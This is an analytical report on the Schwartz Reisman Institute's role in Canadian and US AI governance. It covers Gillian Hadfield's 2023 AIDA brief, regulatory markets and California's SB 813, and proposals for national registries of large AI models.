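# The Schwartz Reisman Institute's influence on Canadian and international AI governance

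## The institute and its part in Canadian AI policy

The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society (SRI) is a research institute at the University of Toronto. Its members, who come from computer science, law, economics, philosophy and other fields, study how artificial intelligence (AI) changes society and what governments should do about it. AI governance is the effort to steer AI through laws, standards and public bodies. Three ideas in this field link the institute to its first director, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield. In a *regulatory market*, government sets required outcomes and licenses competing private regulators, and companies must buy the services of one of them. A *model registry* is a government database in which developers must record their most advanced models. *Normative infrastructure*, the broadest of the three, is the shared rules, signals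 and institutions by which a group settles what is acceptable and enforces it.

The institute dates from 2019. That March, the University of Toronto announced a $100 million gift from the business couple Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman. The university's announcement, *$100-million gift from Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman will power Canadian Innovation* (2019), described the gift as the largest in its history and focused mostly on a new innovation centre. But the institute's own account, *Gerald Schwartz & Heather Reisman*, credits the gift with making SRI possible. In July, the university named Gillian Hadfield director and holder of a new chair (Vendeville, *Gillian Hadfield appointed inaugural director of U of T's Schwartz Reisman Institute*, 2019).

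Before joining the institute, Hadfield was a professor of law and economics at the University of Southern California from 2001 to 2018, according to International Center for Law & Economics' *Gillian Hadfield*. Schmidt Sciences' *Gillian Hadfield* also lists a post as senior policy adviser at OpenAI. She stepped down as SRI's director in December 2023, and Schmidt Sciences now lists her at Johns Hopkins University in the United States. Work she did under other affiliations, or has done since stepping down, does not count as the institute's influence just because she once directed it.

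Kelly Lyons, a professor of information, filled in as director until July 2024, when the computer security researcher David Lie began a four-year term. The university split Hadfield's chair between Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, both AI safety researchers who were then also working with the AI company Anthropic. *David Lie appointed Director of SRI* (Schwartz Reisman Institute, 2024) describes these changes, which shifted the institute's leadership from law towards computer science. SRI also has policy researchers, such as Maggie Arai and Jamie Sandhu, and many faculty affiliates whose main jobs are elsewhere in the university. The security writer Bruce Schneier joined as a visiting senior policy fellow for 2025–26.

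### Legal infrastructure, and how to test for influence

Hadfield's proposals share a focus on *legal infrastructure*, the institutions and processes that produce and enforce rules, as distinct from the rules themselves. A speed limit is a rule, for example, and it can't be enforced without infrastructure such as a licensing office, a vehicle register, a traffic court and police patrols. Hadfield argues that legislators keep writing rules for AI when nobody has built the equivalent offices and registers. The institute began with much the same aim. *Research Leadership Team*, the institute's announcement of its first research leads, promised "new technical, regulatory, and governance tools" for AI.

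Canadian law already forbids a bank from discriminating when it uses a model to decide who gets a loan, but no one can tell the bank before launch which test the model has to pass. The bank can shelve the model, or launch it and wait for a regulator or a court to judge it. Another rule against discrimination would not change this. Hadfield used nearly this example in her *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2023), the brief on Canada's AI bill that is the best evidence of what she wanted from the federal government.

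The influence of ideas like these is easy to overstate. Scholars and civil servants read the same news and attend the same conferences, so a government may arrive at a registry or a certification scheme without having heard of SRI. Five questions help to sort the cases. Did anyone put the idea to lawmakers? Did people outside the institute take it up? Did a legislator write it into a bill? Did the bill become law? Is there a documented link, such as a citation, testimony or sponsorship, between the result and whoever proposed the idea? Without that link, the evidence shows only a resemblance, even if the answer to the first four questions is yes.

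### The 2023 brief on AIDA

Canada's only attempt at a general AI statute was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which the government introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. It placed duties on companies that build or run "high-impact" AI systems but left the definition of that term to later regulations. Many of the people the government consulted disliked leaving the definition to regulations. On 3 October 2023, the minister responsible, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the House of Commons industry committee an outline of amendments. Hadfield's brief followed on 6 November, and the full text of the amendments came on 28 November.

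Hadfield wanted Parliament to pass AIDA as soon as possible, and her brief made six recommendations for fixing it. She listed the SRI directorship among her titles but wrote in the first person, as a scholar and member of the federal AI Advisory Council, so the brief is more her own work than the institute's.

Hadfield's first recommendation was to extend AIDA's provisions on harm, which covered injury to individuals, to systemic harms, such as trading algorithms that destabilise a financial market by reacting to one another. It also included a mandatory registry of large models, with confidential disclosures to government. The minister partly addressed systemic harm. Under the amendments, which the Government of Canada (2023) sent to the committee with an explanatory guide, cabinet would have to consider "social harms" before changing the list of high-impact uses, and the list included content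 moderation because of its cumulative effect on society. The amendments would also require developers of general-purpose systems, including large language models, to assess and reduce risks before release, allow for human oversight, report serious incidents and keep records. *Bill C-27* (2023), the law firm Fasken's topic-by-topic review of the amendments, describes no registry.

The second recommendation was the most distinctive. The government expected to need two years after passage to write AIDA's regulations, and Hadfield thought this delay would undo much of the bill's benefit. As a stopgap, she proposed *safe harbours*, which are time-limited guidelines that shield a company from liability as long as it follows them. A company might qualify by showing that its system is equally accurate across a defined set of demographic groups. For the longer term, she proposed regulatory markets.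 Neither proposal appears in Fasken's summary. The minister added a more conventional requirement that each company write its own "accountability framework", covering staff roles, risk policies and data policies, which a public official could demand to see.

On the meaning of "high-impact" she and the minister disagreed outright. Champagne proposed seven classes of use:

- employment decisions
- decisions about who receives services and at what price
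- biometric processing
- content moderation
- health care and emergency services
- courts and tribunals
- policing

Hadfield argued that a list of this kind is both too broad and too narrow. It covers software that books hospital appointments because health care is listed, even though the software's impact may be small, but it omits a chatbot that replaces a child's tutor because education is not listed. She preferred to judge systems by the size of their impact, whatever the sector. The government had a reasonable answer on the booking software, which would need only minimal safeguards because duties within a class would scale with risk. The tutoring chatbot would not be covered until cabinet added a class, which the amendments allowed it to do by regulation. The dispute was over whether to match the rules more closely to each system's impact or make them more predictable. Champagne told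 the committee that the most consistent feedback on the bill had been a request for clarity, and a company can check itself against a list far more easily than against a standard of "degree of impact".

The fourth issue was trade. The minister wanted AIDA's definitions and scope to align with the European Union's AI Act and with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, since businesses had complained about the cost of differing regimes. Hadfield thought Canada would lose sovereignty by copying a law that no Canadian had helped to write. She proposed mutual recognition instead, in which each country accepts systems that comply with the other's rules, much as Germany accepts an Ontario driver's licence. The amendments followed the minister's plan. Hadfield's proposal also had a practical weakness, because no Canadian statute could oblige the European Union to accept Canadian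 approvals.

The last two recommendations defended the original bill. Critics wanted the proposed AI and Data Commissioner to be an independent officer of Parliament, because the department that would house the office was also responsible for promoting the industry. Hadfield wanted the minister to keep appointing the commissioner. She argued that enforcement would involve political trade-offs, and that a watchdog with a purely protective mandate would attend to harms and neglect benefits. The amendments fell between the two positions. According to Fasken, the commissioner would gain statutory powers to compel documents, conduct audits and share information with other regulators, and could use them independently of the minister, but only the minister could issue orders.

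Hadfield also asked the committee to leave the detail to regulations, which a government can amend faster than a statute. The minister moved much of the detail into the bill, though he kept the list of classes open to change by regulation. Hadfield's request is in tension with her own complaint about the two-year wait. The safe harbours were meant to cover that period, and without them the case for a statute with little detail is weaker.

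The amendments adopted neither of the new institutions Hadfield proposed, and they went against her on definitions, trade and detail. They came closer to her view on systemic harm, but the timing means she can be given little credit for that. The minister said in his November letter that the amendments correspond to the areas in his October outline, including general-purpose systems. The committee already had that outline when Hadfield wrote.

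None of it became law. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation, and the prorogation of Parliament ended every unfinished bill, including C-27 (Baker McKenzie, *An election is looming*, 2025). Everyone else's proposals for AIDA failed with the bill, so its failure is weak evidence about SRI's influence in particular. The November 2023 text is better evidence, because it shows what the government chose while it still hoped to pass the bill. Five weeks after the prorogation, SRI's Maggie Arai pointed to what remained in *What's Next After AIDA?* (2025): provincial laws such as Ontario's Bill 194, sector regulators, and the Treasury Board's rules for the federal government's own use of AI.

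### Other routes to Ottawa

Hadfield's seat on the AI Advisory Council gave her more direct access to the government than a written brief could. It is hard to trace how she used that access. In his letter of 28 November, Champagne thanks stakeholders and parliamentarians in general terms and does not name any advisers.

The institute's own work has been less dramatic and in places better documented. Between mid-2022 and 2024 its researchers surveyed the world's AI standards for the Standards Council of Canada, the federal body that oversees standard-setting, and the council published the result. This is a documented link between SRI's analysis and a public body, but the research concerns how standards can support the checking of AI systems, which is some distance from a decision to regulate. In the same period SRI researchers wrote a policy brief on adapting "governance infrastructure" to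 an economy that AI has transformed. The brief was for CIFAR, the research organisation that runs Canada's programme of AI chairs. The institute also held a roundtable on AI in financial services with the Business Development Bank of Canada in June 2022. A later white paper argued that regulators of financial AI could build on existing consumer protection. The institute lists all of these among its reports, together with work by an international Certification Working Group on what a trustworthy market in AI certificates would need.

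SRI probably reached its widest audience abroad through an opinion survey. Peter Loewen, then an associate director of SRI, led a study of attitudes to AI in 21 countries with the Policy, Elections and Representation Lab at the university's Munk School. The questions covered job loss, deepfakes and state regulation, and the answers differed sharply by region. Stanford University used and credited data from the project in its 2024 AI Index, an annual compendium that policymakers and journalists consult widely. Few of SRI's policy proposals in Canada have a similar record of credited use. But the survey data only describes public opinion, and a reader of the index could use it to support almost any policy.

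SRI also answers government consultations. It responded to Canada's plans for international privacy certifications, and in 2026 it made a larger effort on AI transparency. The Government of Canada (2026) opened that consultation on 23 July, and it ran until 23 September (Canadian HR Reporter, *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency*, 2026). The institute drew on 20 affiliated researchers and sent in nine recommendations, arguing that transparency is a form of "information infrastructure". The vocabulary was still recognisably Hadfield's, though she had left more than two years earlier. The institute summarises the submission in *What's Happening*.

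It is unclear whether such submissions change policy. When the government consulted on its new AI strategy in October 2025, it received more than 11,300 responses. Some civil society groups found the online survey so slanted that they boycotted it and set up a "People's Consultation" instead. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the legal scholar Teresa Scassa criticized the government's summary for omitting the controversy, and thought officials should have learned from the criticism they received for consulting too little on AIDA. In a process like this, even a well-argued brief from a university institute is one of thousands of responses, and the officials who sort them decide how much weight it gets.

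### The 2026 strategy

The Government of Canada published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 4 June 2026 under the title "AI for All". The strategy contains no successor to AIDA and does not mention SRI. The minister credits a 28-member expert task force but does not name its members, so the document does not show whether anyone from the institute took part. Hadfield's AIDA brief was a written submission, so it does not show whether anyone from SRI has testified in person.

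The government chose to regulate AI through laws on other subjects. A companion paper, the Government of Canada's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* (2026), lists them. Bill C-36 would modernise privacy law and require more openness about automated decisions. Bill C-34 would create an online safety regime that covers social media and chatbots. Parliament had already passed measures on sexualised deepfakes and AI-enabled election misinformation. The government also asked questions about five areas of transparency, including the reporting of AI incidents and the tracking of AI agents, and stated that the strategy "does not predetermine the outcomes".

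Bill C-34 is a good case for testing SRI's influence. It contains rules against chatbots that pose as licensed professionals or encourage emotional dependency. In policy briefs on therapy chatbots and AI companions, SRI has warned about misleading advice, manipulation and addiction. This close overlap does not yet establish influence. It would also be expected if the government and SRI were responding to the same news stories, and the government's account of the bill cites no SRI work.

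The federal strategy promises a "Canada Trusted AI Certification" programme to help people identify trustworthy products, and renewed money for the Standards Council's AI work to help a market in testing and certification grow. SRI had worked on both subjects for years, once for the council. Federal policy comes closest to the institute's agenda here, and the standards report makes a connection plausible. But the strategy describes a label for shoppers and does not mention requiring companies to obtain it. If certification is voluntary, the least careful developers can go without it. Hadfield's scheme depends on a mandatory system in which companies must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, and the government can withdraw the licence if the regulator fails.

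The federal government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, after setting aside $50 million for it in that April's budget. The safety institute funds and carries out research on the risks of advanced AI. SRI's policy team published a comparison of its British, American and European counterparts and asked what expertise and authority the Canadian body would need. The 2026 strategy commits $50 million to expanding it, partly so that it can carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". The strategy also offers $700 million for computing power for smaller firms and $500 million for a fund to invest in Canadian technology companies. It aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034. Trust is a central theme of the strategy, chiefly as a condition for adoption.

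### Who has the government's ear

Other Canadian institutions are much closer to the federal government. The strategy counts three national AI institutes among the country's AI resources: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. They are to share $130 million for commercialisation. CIFAR's chairs programme, which funds researchers at all three, is to grow from 130 holders to nearly 200. These bodies deliver federal programmes, so officials work with them routinely. SRI began with a private gift and has no comparable role in the strategy.

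A fairer comparison is with other centres that work mainly on policy. The Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, and McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy both study technology and public life, and the strategy names neither of them. By this rough measure, the strategy gives prominence to organisations that build AI or train people to build it, and SRI was not singled out for omission. In October 2024, SRI and the Dais co-hosted an event on election security with Rogers Cybersecure Catalyst, a cybersecurity centre, which led to a report with recommendations for policymakers.

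The division is less sharp among individuals. Lie is a faculty affiliate at Vector. Grosse, Duvenaud and the SRI associate director Sheila McIlraith all held Canada CIFAR AI Chairs there when SRI announced its new leadership in 2024, and Hadfield had held one before them. Sources differ in how they describe Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher whose laboratory drew worldwide attention in June 2026 by demonstrating an AI-powered computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Happening* lists him as a faculty affiliate. University of Toronto's *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models* (2026) describes him as an engineering professor and a Vector faculty member with a CIFAR chair, and mentions SRI as the host of his next talk. When someone like Papernot advises a government, three or four institutions can claim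 some of the credit, and SRI's claim is seldom the strongest.

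## Regulatory markets and the verification laws of 2026

Regulatory markets, which Hadfield recommended without success for Canada's AIDA, have gone furthest in the United States. SRI can claim a share in developing the idea, but Hadfield first proposed it in her 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*, before the institute existed. She and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark applied it to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, a December 2019 preprint, when she had been SRI's director for five months. The fullest version, their *Regulatory Markets* (2026), came out after she had moved to Johns Hopkins.

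### How the model works

Hadfield and Clark want to fix two deficits. The *technical deficit* is that legislatures and public agencies can't turn a legal duty, such as the duty not to discriminate, into technical requirements as fast as AI changes. Governments respond by leaving the details to AI companies and industry-led standards bodies. This creates the *democratic deficit*, because people whom voters can't remove then decide how much bias or risk is acceptable. One of their examples is a 2021 report on bias from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which offers statistical measures for a question that judges, juries and regulators settle elsewhere in the economy. The public also has to pay to read such documents. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by summer 2022.

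In a regulatory market, government sets outcomes, which can be numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or principles, such as public confidence in road safety. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes. Each AI company chooses its regulator and can switch. The regulator writes the technical requirements, checks that its customers meet them and penalises those that don't. Government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose customers miss the outcomes.

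The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but, in theory, not on strictness, because their licences all require the same outcomes. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to attract investment in research. Monitoring AI will take new technology, much of it AI, and they think investors will fund it only if customers have to buy it. The regulators could also work across borders. A facial recognition company might hire one regulator licensed in both Canada and Japan and use one kind of test to enter both markets, while each country kept its own targets for fair treatment of different groups.

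This is stricter than self-regulation, in which a company or its trade body writes the rules it will follow. It also goes beyond ordinary auditing, in which an auditor usually checks a client against somebody else's standard. A licensed private regulator writes the standard and enforces it, and no company in the industry can opt out. The closest existing body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that makes rules for American securities brokers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve those rules. According to Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), FINRA differs from a licensed private regulator because it has no competitors and the SEC does not oversee it by measuring outcomes.

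A hypothetical example shows how a regulatory market works. Suppose a government decides that hiring software may not shortlist equally qualified men and women at rates more than 5 percentage points apart. It licenses two private regulators, Alder and Birch. Alder charges $200,000 a year and tests each customer's software every month with pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Birch charges $120,000 a year and inspects the training data once. Of 40 software makers, 15 choose Alder and 25 choose Birch. A year later the government runs its own paired applications through ten products from each group. The products under Alder show an average gap of 3 points, and none exceeds 5. Those under Birch average 8 points, and seven of the ten exceed the limit. The government suspends Birch's licence, and Birch's customers have 90 days to sign with another licensed regulator or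 leave the market.

The system has worked as designed, but it has still done harm. Birch's customers were in good standing with the government for a whole year, because under the model a company that satisfies its licensed regulator has satisfied the state. Rejected applicants suffered from the mistake. Alder is now the only regulator left, with 25 new customers, and the government can hardly suspend it too, so a real scheme would need more than two regulators.

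### Objections and replies

The example depends on the government's ability to measure the gap for itself. Hadfield argues that an agency can judge performance without knowing which technology or process achieves it. That is plausible for road accidents, which are frequent and leave records. For biological weapons, the outcome she suggests is that an AI model should not make it more likely that a non-state group could build one than existing tools already do. Her argument is much less plausible there, because nobody can count such attacks and compare the averages.

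For this case, Hadfield and Clark would begin with a panel of experts that licenses red-teaming firms, which attack an AI model to expose its dangers. A firm would qualify if its tests justified "high confidence" that the model was not vulnerable to such misuse, and the panel would refine this criterion as it learned. This is a sensible start, but the panel would mostly be judging methods, and regulatory markets were supposed to relieve government of that job. The argument for regulatory markets is therefore stronger for common, countable harms such as biased hiring than for rare catastrophes.

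Companies might also shop for the most lenient regulator. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* gives credit rating as an example. Investors originally paid the rating agencies, but in the 1970s the agencies began to charge the companies whose bonds they rated. Meanwhile, the SEC had built ratings into its own rules but did not supervise the agencies, and it shielded them from lawsuits over the accuracy of their ratings. In 2008, whole classes of securities fell from the top rating to junk almost overnight. After errors damaged its reputation, Standard & Poor's recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

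Clark and Hadfield blame this on a lack of oversight, as they do the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let manufacturers' own staff do much of its certification work. In fiscal year 2014, one inspector responsible for nearly 400 such employees reviewed the work of nine. Clark and Hadfield's remedy is to make the private regulators independent of the industry, test their results, limit their market shares if necessary and keep the threat of losing a licence credible. This is a fair reading of both failures, but it makes the scheme depend on government oversight, which failed in both cases. A licence sets a minimum standard only if government can tell when a regulator has fallen below it. Clark and Hadfield also concede that competition may not survive where only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI, since each regulator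 needs several customers and must fear losing them. Few companies develop frontier models, so this concession applies to much of the AI that worries governments most.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Hadfield thinks private regulators are probably no more prone to it than public agencies and may be less so. A private regulator can lose its licence and all its customers if it colludes with them. Its budget doesn't depend on politicians, and its rivals have a reason to report it. Government might have to watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Hadfield argues from incentives and doesn't compare how often each kind of regulator has been captured. A public agency would also still control the licences, and both the private regulators and the AI companies would lobby it. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model can't make up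 for a lack of political will.

### A test with game theory

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models some of these incentives mathematically, with 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies. Each company chooses whether to develop AI safely or to skip precautions, which is faster but risks a disaster. Each regulator chooses whether to invest in good detection tools. In the main scenario, a high-quality regulator has a 60 percent chance of catching an unsafe company and a low-quality one has no chance, but high quality reduces a regulator's profit by one unit. Companies see what their regulator has chosen before they act. Over time, both groups copy the strategies that earn the most.

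The test compares ways for government to pay the regulators. A flat payment per company changes nothing, because low-quality regulators collect it too. A bounty for each unsafe company caught also fails. When a good regulator appears, companies act safely, so the regulator has nobody to catch and cannot recover its costs. It stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. A "vigilant" payment works. Government pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that missed an unsafe company.

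Suppose companies behave safely only when a high-quality regulator is watching. Under the vigilant scheme, a high-quality regulator earns *g* − 1, where *g* is the government's payment. A low-quality regulator earns 0 because the government reclaims its payment. Investing in quality is therefore profitable when *g* exceeds 1, as in the main scenario, where it is 1.2. If low-quality regulators can catch an unsafe company with probability *p*, the threshold rises to 1/(1 − *p*²). Under a bounty, a high-quality regulator earns −1 however large the bounty is, because all the companies it regulates behave safely.

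Vigilant payments made companies safer in cases where society would prefer caution but competition rewards speed. They did not make every company safe, because regulators sometimes became complacent. A single government regulator with the same detection rate eliminated unsafe behaviour in these cases. But it did much worse where the benefits of speed outweighed the risk, because it kept slowing down companies that society would prefer to leave alone, while private regulators mostly stopped investing there.

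The case for a regulatory market therefore depends on how dangerous AI is. Bova and colleagues gave an illustration for large language models, assuming a risk of disaster around 50 percent and a fourfold gain in speed from skipping precautions. Under those assumptions, they expected the scheme mainly to over-regulate. It looked much better once they counted harm to outsiders, for example harm equal to a fifth of the benefit of having the technology sooner.

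The model assumes that government always finds out when a regulator has missed an unsafe company, but sceptics doubt that government has the capacity to monitor regulators this well. The model also assigns companies to regulators, so it can't show whether companies would shop for a lenient one. According to the paper, companies can be expected to pay more to regulators they believe will judge them favourably.

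### SRI's workshop

SRI tried to move the proposal towards practice on 15 April 2024, when it brought together 33 experts from across North America. Hadfield, by then SRI's former director, presented the idea. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* describes three gaps that the participants found:

- **Government capacity:** governments need clear goals for safe AI, more technical expertise and faster processes for overseeing private regulators.
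- **Market infrastructure:** the market needs licensing systems, insurance and clear guidance.
- **Implementation:** pilot projects need to test the approach and refine the tools for licensing and evaluation.

The institute presents these as steps toward a working market and maintains that the model can work and the open question is how. The lack of government capacity is a bigger problem than this position suggests. Without clear goals and people who can measure whether they are met, a government has no basis for granting or withdrawing a licence. The institute also pointed to TELUS, a telecoms company that worked with the evaluation firm Armilla AI to test a customer service tool for bias and robustness. The project shows that Canada has firms able to do such work, but SRI describes no licence or government-set outcome behind it, and those are the hardest parts of a regulatory market to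 build.

### California's SB 813

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records. In 2025 its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the contents with a plan for certifying AI. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, an early committee analysis and summaries of the successive versions.

Under the 2025 plan, California's Attorney General would designate private certifying bodies for renewable three-year terms. Each body would submit a plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would then certify AI models and applications, and withdraw certification from any that fell short. Developers did not have to take part, but in the original version, certification would have protected them from nearly all claims for personal injury or property damage. After the committee analysis in April 2025 criticised this,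 McNerney agreed to a weaker version, in which a court would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise.

Consumer groups objected most to the legal protection. A coalition that included the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy imagined a certified armed drone accidentally bringing down a passenger plane, with its developer free of liability. The coalition wanted the state to require regulation instead. It also thought the bill gave the Attorney General too little guidance, and doubted that any organisation could qualify as a certifier except perhaps the bill's own sponsor. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already take a company's compliance with good standards into account. TechNet, an industry group, opposed the bill because it wanted California to use established bodies such as ISO and feared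 that new certifiers would exclude companies' expertise. The committee analysis warned that certifiers competing for business would be tempted to lower their standards. Hadfield and Clark try to answer this objection with licensing.

By January 2026 McNerney had removed the presumption of reasonable care and transferred the Attorney General's role to a new state commission, which would designate independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Senate passed that version by 31 votes to 7 on 27 January, according to FastDemocracy's bill log, *SB 813* (2026). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses the June version, which gave the commission seven members and required it to publish two kinds of standard. One would test compliance with state law, and the other would identify systems that went well beyond it. This version came closest to having the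 government set outcomes, but the legislature later dropped the commission and both kinds of standard.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 9 September 2026, according to the official text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The act gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. An IVO may charge the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. It must report each year on its methods and on any changes in funding that affect its independence. No developer has to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

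| Feature | Regulatory market | SB 813 in 2025 | SB 813 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to buy | Yes | No, but certification brought legal protection | No |
| Licence | Regulators need one to operate | Three-year designation, which the Attorney General could revoke | Designation, which the agency can end; other auditors may still work |
| Government-set outcomes | Yes | In part: the Attorney General judged each body's plan for reducing risk | No: each IVO proposes its own metrics |
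| Competition | For customers who must buy | For customers who want legal protection | For customers who volunteer |

The act keeps little of the model except state-approved private evaluators. Because each IVO proposes its own metrics, private bodies will again decide how to judge acceptable risk, which is the democratic deficit that Hadfield and Clark set out to fix. Losing a designation is also a weak threat when customers don't need a designated evaluator.

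Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Under the 2025 version of the bill, registered auditors could carry out audits required by other laws. The registry could eventually support a duty to buy, but as of July 2026 California had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

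Hadfield's documented link to the bill is her role with Fathom, the organisation that sponsored it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source, and both committee analyses identify it as the sponsor, which in California means the outside group behind a bill. Sponsorship alone does not show how much of the text Hadfield shaped. The case for crediting SRI is weaker, because Hadfield had left the directorship more than a year before the bill appeared, and the only listed supporters in April 2025 were Fathom and 21 individuals.

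### Other states and Congress

Connecticut and Virginia have been more cautious. Connecticut's measure allows a pilot with up to five IVOs. This leaves room for competition and could provide the kind of trial that SRI's workshop recommended, but approval for a pilot carries much less weight than a licence on which a whole industry depends. Virginia chose to study whether such a scheme is feasible, so it has no purchase requirement, licences or outcomes to compare with the regulatory markets model. Connecticut's use of the term "IVO" suggests that its measure and California's act share a source, but the term alone doesn't establish that they do.

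At the federal level, Anthropic, Clark's company, has proposed nearly the reverse of California's law. A framework it released in June 2026 would require developers of the most advanced AI to regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer, would see the developer's unredacted risk report and would publish a review. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the FAA as his model for regulating AI, although Clark and Hadfield had used that agency's dealings with Boeing as a warning.

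Anthropic later circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. The draft would not require evaluators to hold a licence, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. A duty to hire an evaluator would create the guaranteed customers that Hadfield and Clark want. But they rely mainly on licensing to keep companies from shopping for leniency, and an evaluator with no licence to lose has less reason to be strict with the developer that pays it.

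## Registries for AI models and agents

A government can't license regulators for AI models, or check their results, unless it knows which models exist and who built them. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a registry to collect this information. It was published in July 2023, while Hadfield was SRI's director. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, then led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the think tank that published the article. Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publishing company. Hadfield repeated the proposal four months later in her AIDA brief.

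### The 2023 proposal

Developers would have to register any generative model above a set threshold of size and capability with a national office. The threshold would start slightly above GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Developers would describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not have to hand over the model or the data files. Hadfield's 2026 account of the scheme adds the developer's safety tests and the model's known risks to this list. Developers would not have to run any particular test or meet a standard. Those that gave false or inadequate information could lose their registration.

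The office would keep these disclosures confidential, partly to protect trade secrets and partly because the scheme exists to inform officials. Tax authorities similarly see a company's accounts without publishing them.

Buyers would do much of the enforcement. It would be illegal to use a model that lacks a required registration, and in the 2026 version commercial buyers would face penalties for failing to check. Hadfield compares this with an employer's duty to confirm that a new employee may work in the country. Foreign developers would also have to register to serve customers in the country.

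Hadfield's 2026 paper adds an "off-switch", which depends on the buyer's duty. Suppose a hospital's software sends questions to a chatbot on the developer's servers and checks the model's registration each time. Another developer then discloses that models of this kind can help a novice make a pathogen. The office suspends the chatbot's registration, and the hospital's software stops sending questions. Hadfield treats this continuous checking as a technical design problem that still needs work.

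### The argument from legibility

Hadfield mainly justifies registries by arguing that a state can't regulate what it can't see. She takes the term *legibility* from political scientist James Scott, who described how states made land and people visible to officials. Tax collectors needed maps that showed who was responsible for each plot, and China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames from the 4th century BCE. Modern states register companies, doctors, cars and pesticides.

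Hadfield argues that most AI before ChatGPT was already legible to regulators because it did one job inside a product or business they knew. A general-purpose model can be used almost anywhere. No established science predicts what it will be able to do, and its developer keeps the details secret. Regulators can crash-test a car themselves, but they can't repeat the training of a frontier model. Officials have little evidence of their own when leading scientists disagree about whether such models threaten humanity.

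This is a good argument for collecting information, and people can accept it without accepting the more alarming forecasts. But Scott's book is about state schemes that failed, often because officials trusted a simplified map. A registry of model sizes could mislead officials in the same way if size stopped being a good indicator of capability.

### Registration, licensing and reporting

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, distinguish registration from licensing by how much review officials carry out. An official usually examines an applicant against a standard before granting a licence, while registration is closer to filing a form. Public transparency rules inform customers, researchers and voters, whereas a confidential registry informs the government. Incident reports are made after something has gone wrong, and a registry helps officials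 tell whether two reports concern the same model. California's new registry under AB 1405 lists auditors, not models.

The power to suspend a model makes registration look more like licensing. In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues mentioned de-registration only as a penalty for bad disclosures. By 2026, Hadfield wanted officials to be able to suspend a model because of its risks. Officials would then need a standard for how much risk is too much, and developers would need their continuing approval to stay in business. A statute could keep registration distinct from licensing by limiting suspension to emergencies and giving developers a quick appeal, but the proposal includes neither safeguard.

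### The 2024 registry study

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser et al., 2024), written for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, works out the design. Hadfield, who had stepped down at SRI nine months earlier, was one of its four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on the work.

The study compares AI with industries that already have registries. The US Food and Drug Administration registers food facilities, drug makers and medical devices. The EU's REACH regulation requires companies to register chemicals they produce or import in quantities above one tonne a year and to supply safety data. American laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens must disclose who has access to them. Officials inspect the laboratories and check the backgrounds of key staff.

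McKernon and colleagues conclude that AI developers face unusually light reporting duties. The comparison also exposes a weakness in their own design. Registries for the most dangerous materials come with inspections, while the proposed AI registry would at first rely on what developers report. The main recommendations are:

- **Threshold:** a model qualifies if its training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that measure computing. Very large training datasets or model sizes also qualify. The computing threshold falls to 10²³ FLOP for models with dangerous specialities, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.
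- **Timing:** developers register before public release and review their entries twice a year. Related versions share an entry, and a version needs a full new submission if it exceeds the previous best by about 20 percent.
- **Enforcement:** buyers must check registration, and developers who break the rules pay fines that can rise with their turnover.
- **Confidentiality:** only approved officials see the entries, but anyone can look up whether a model is registered.

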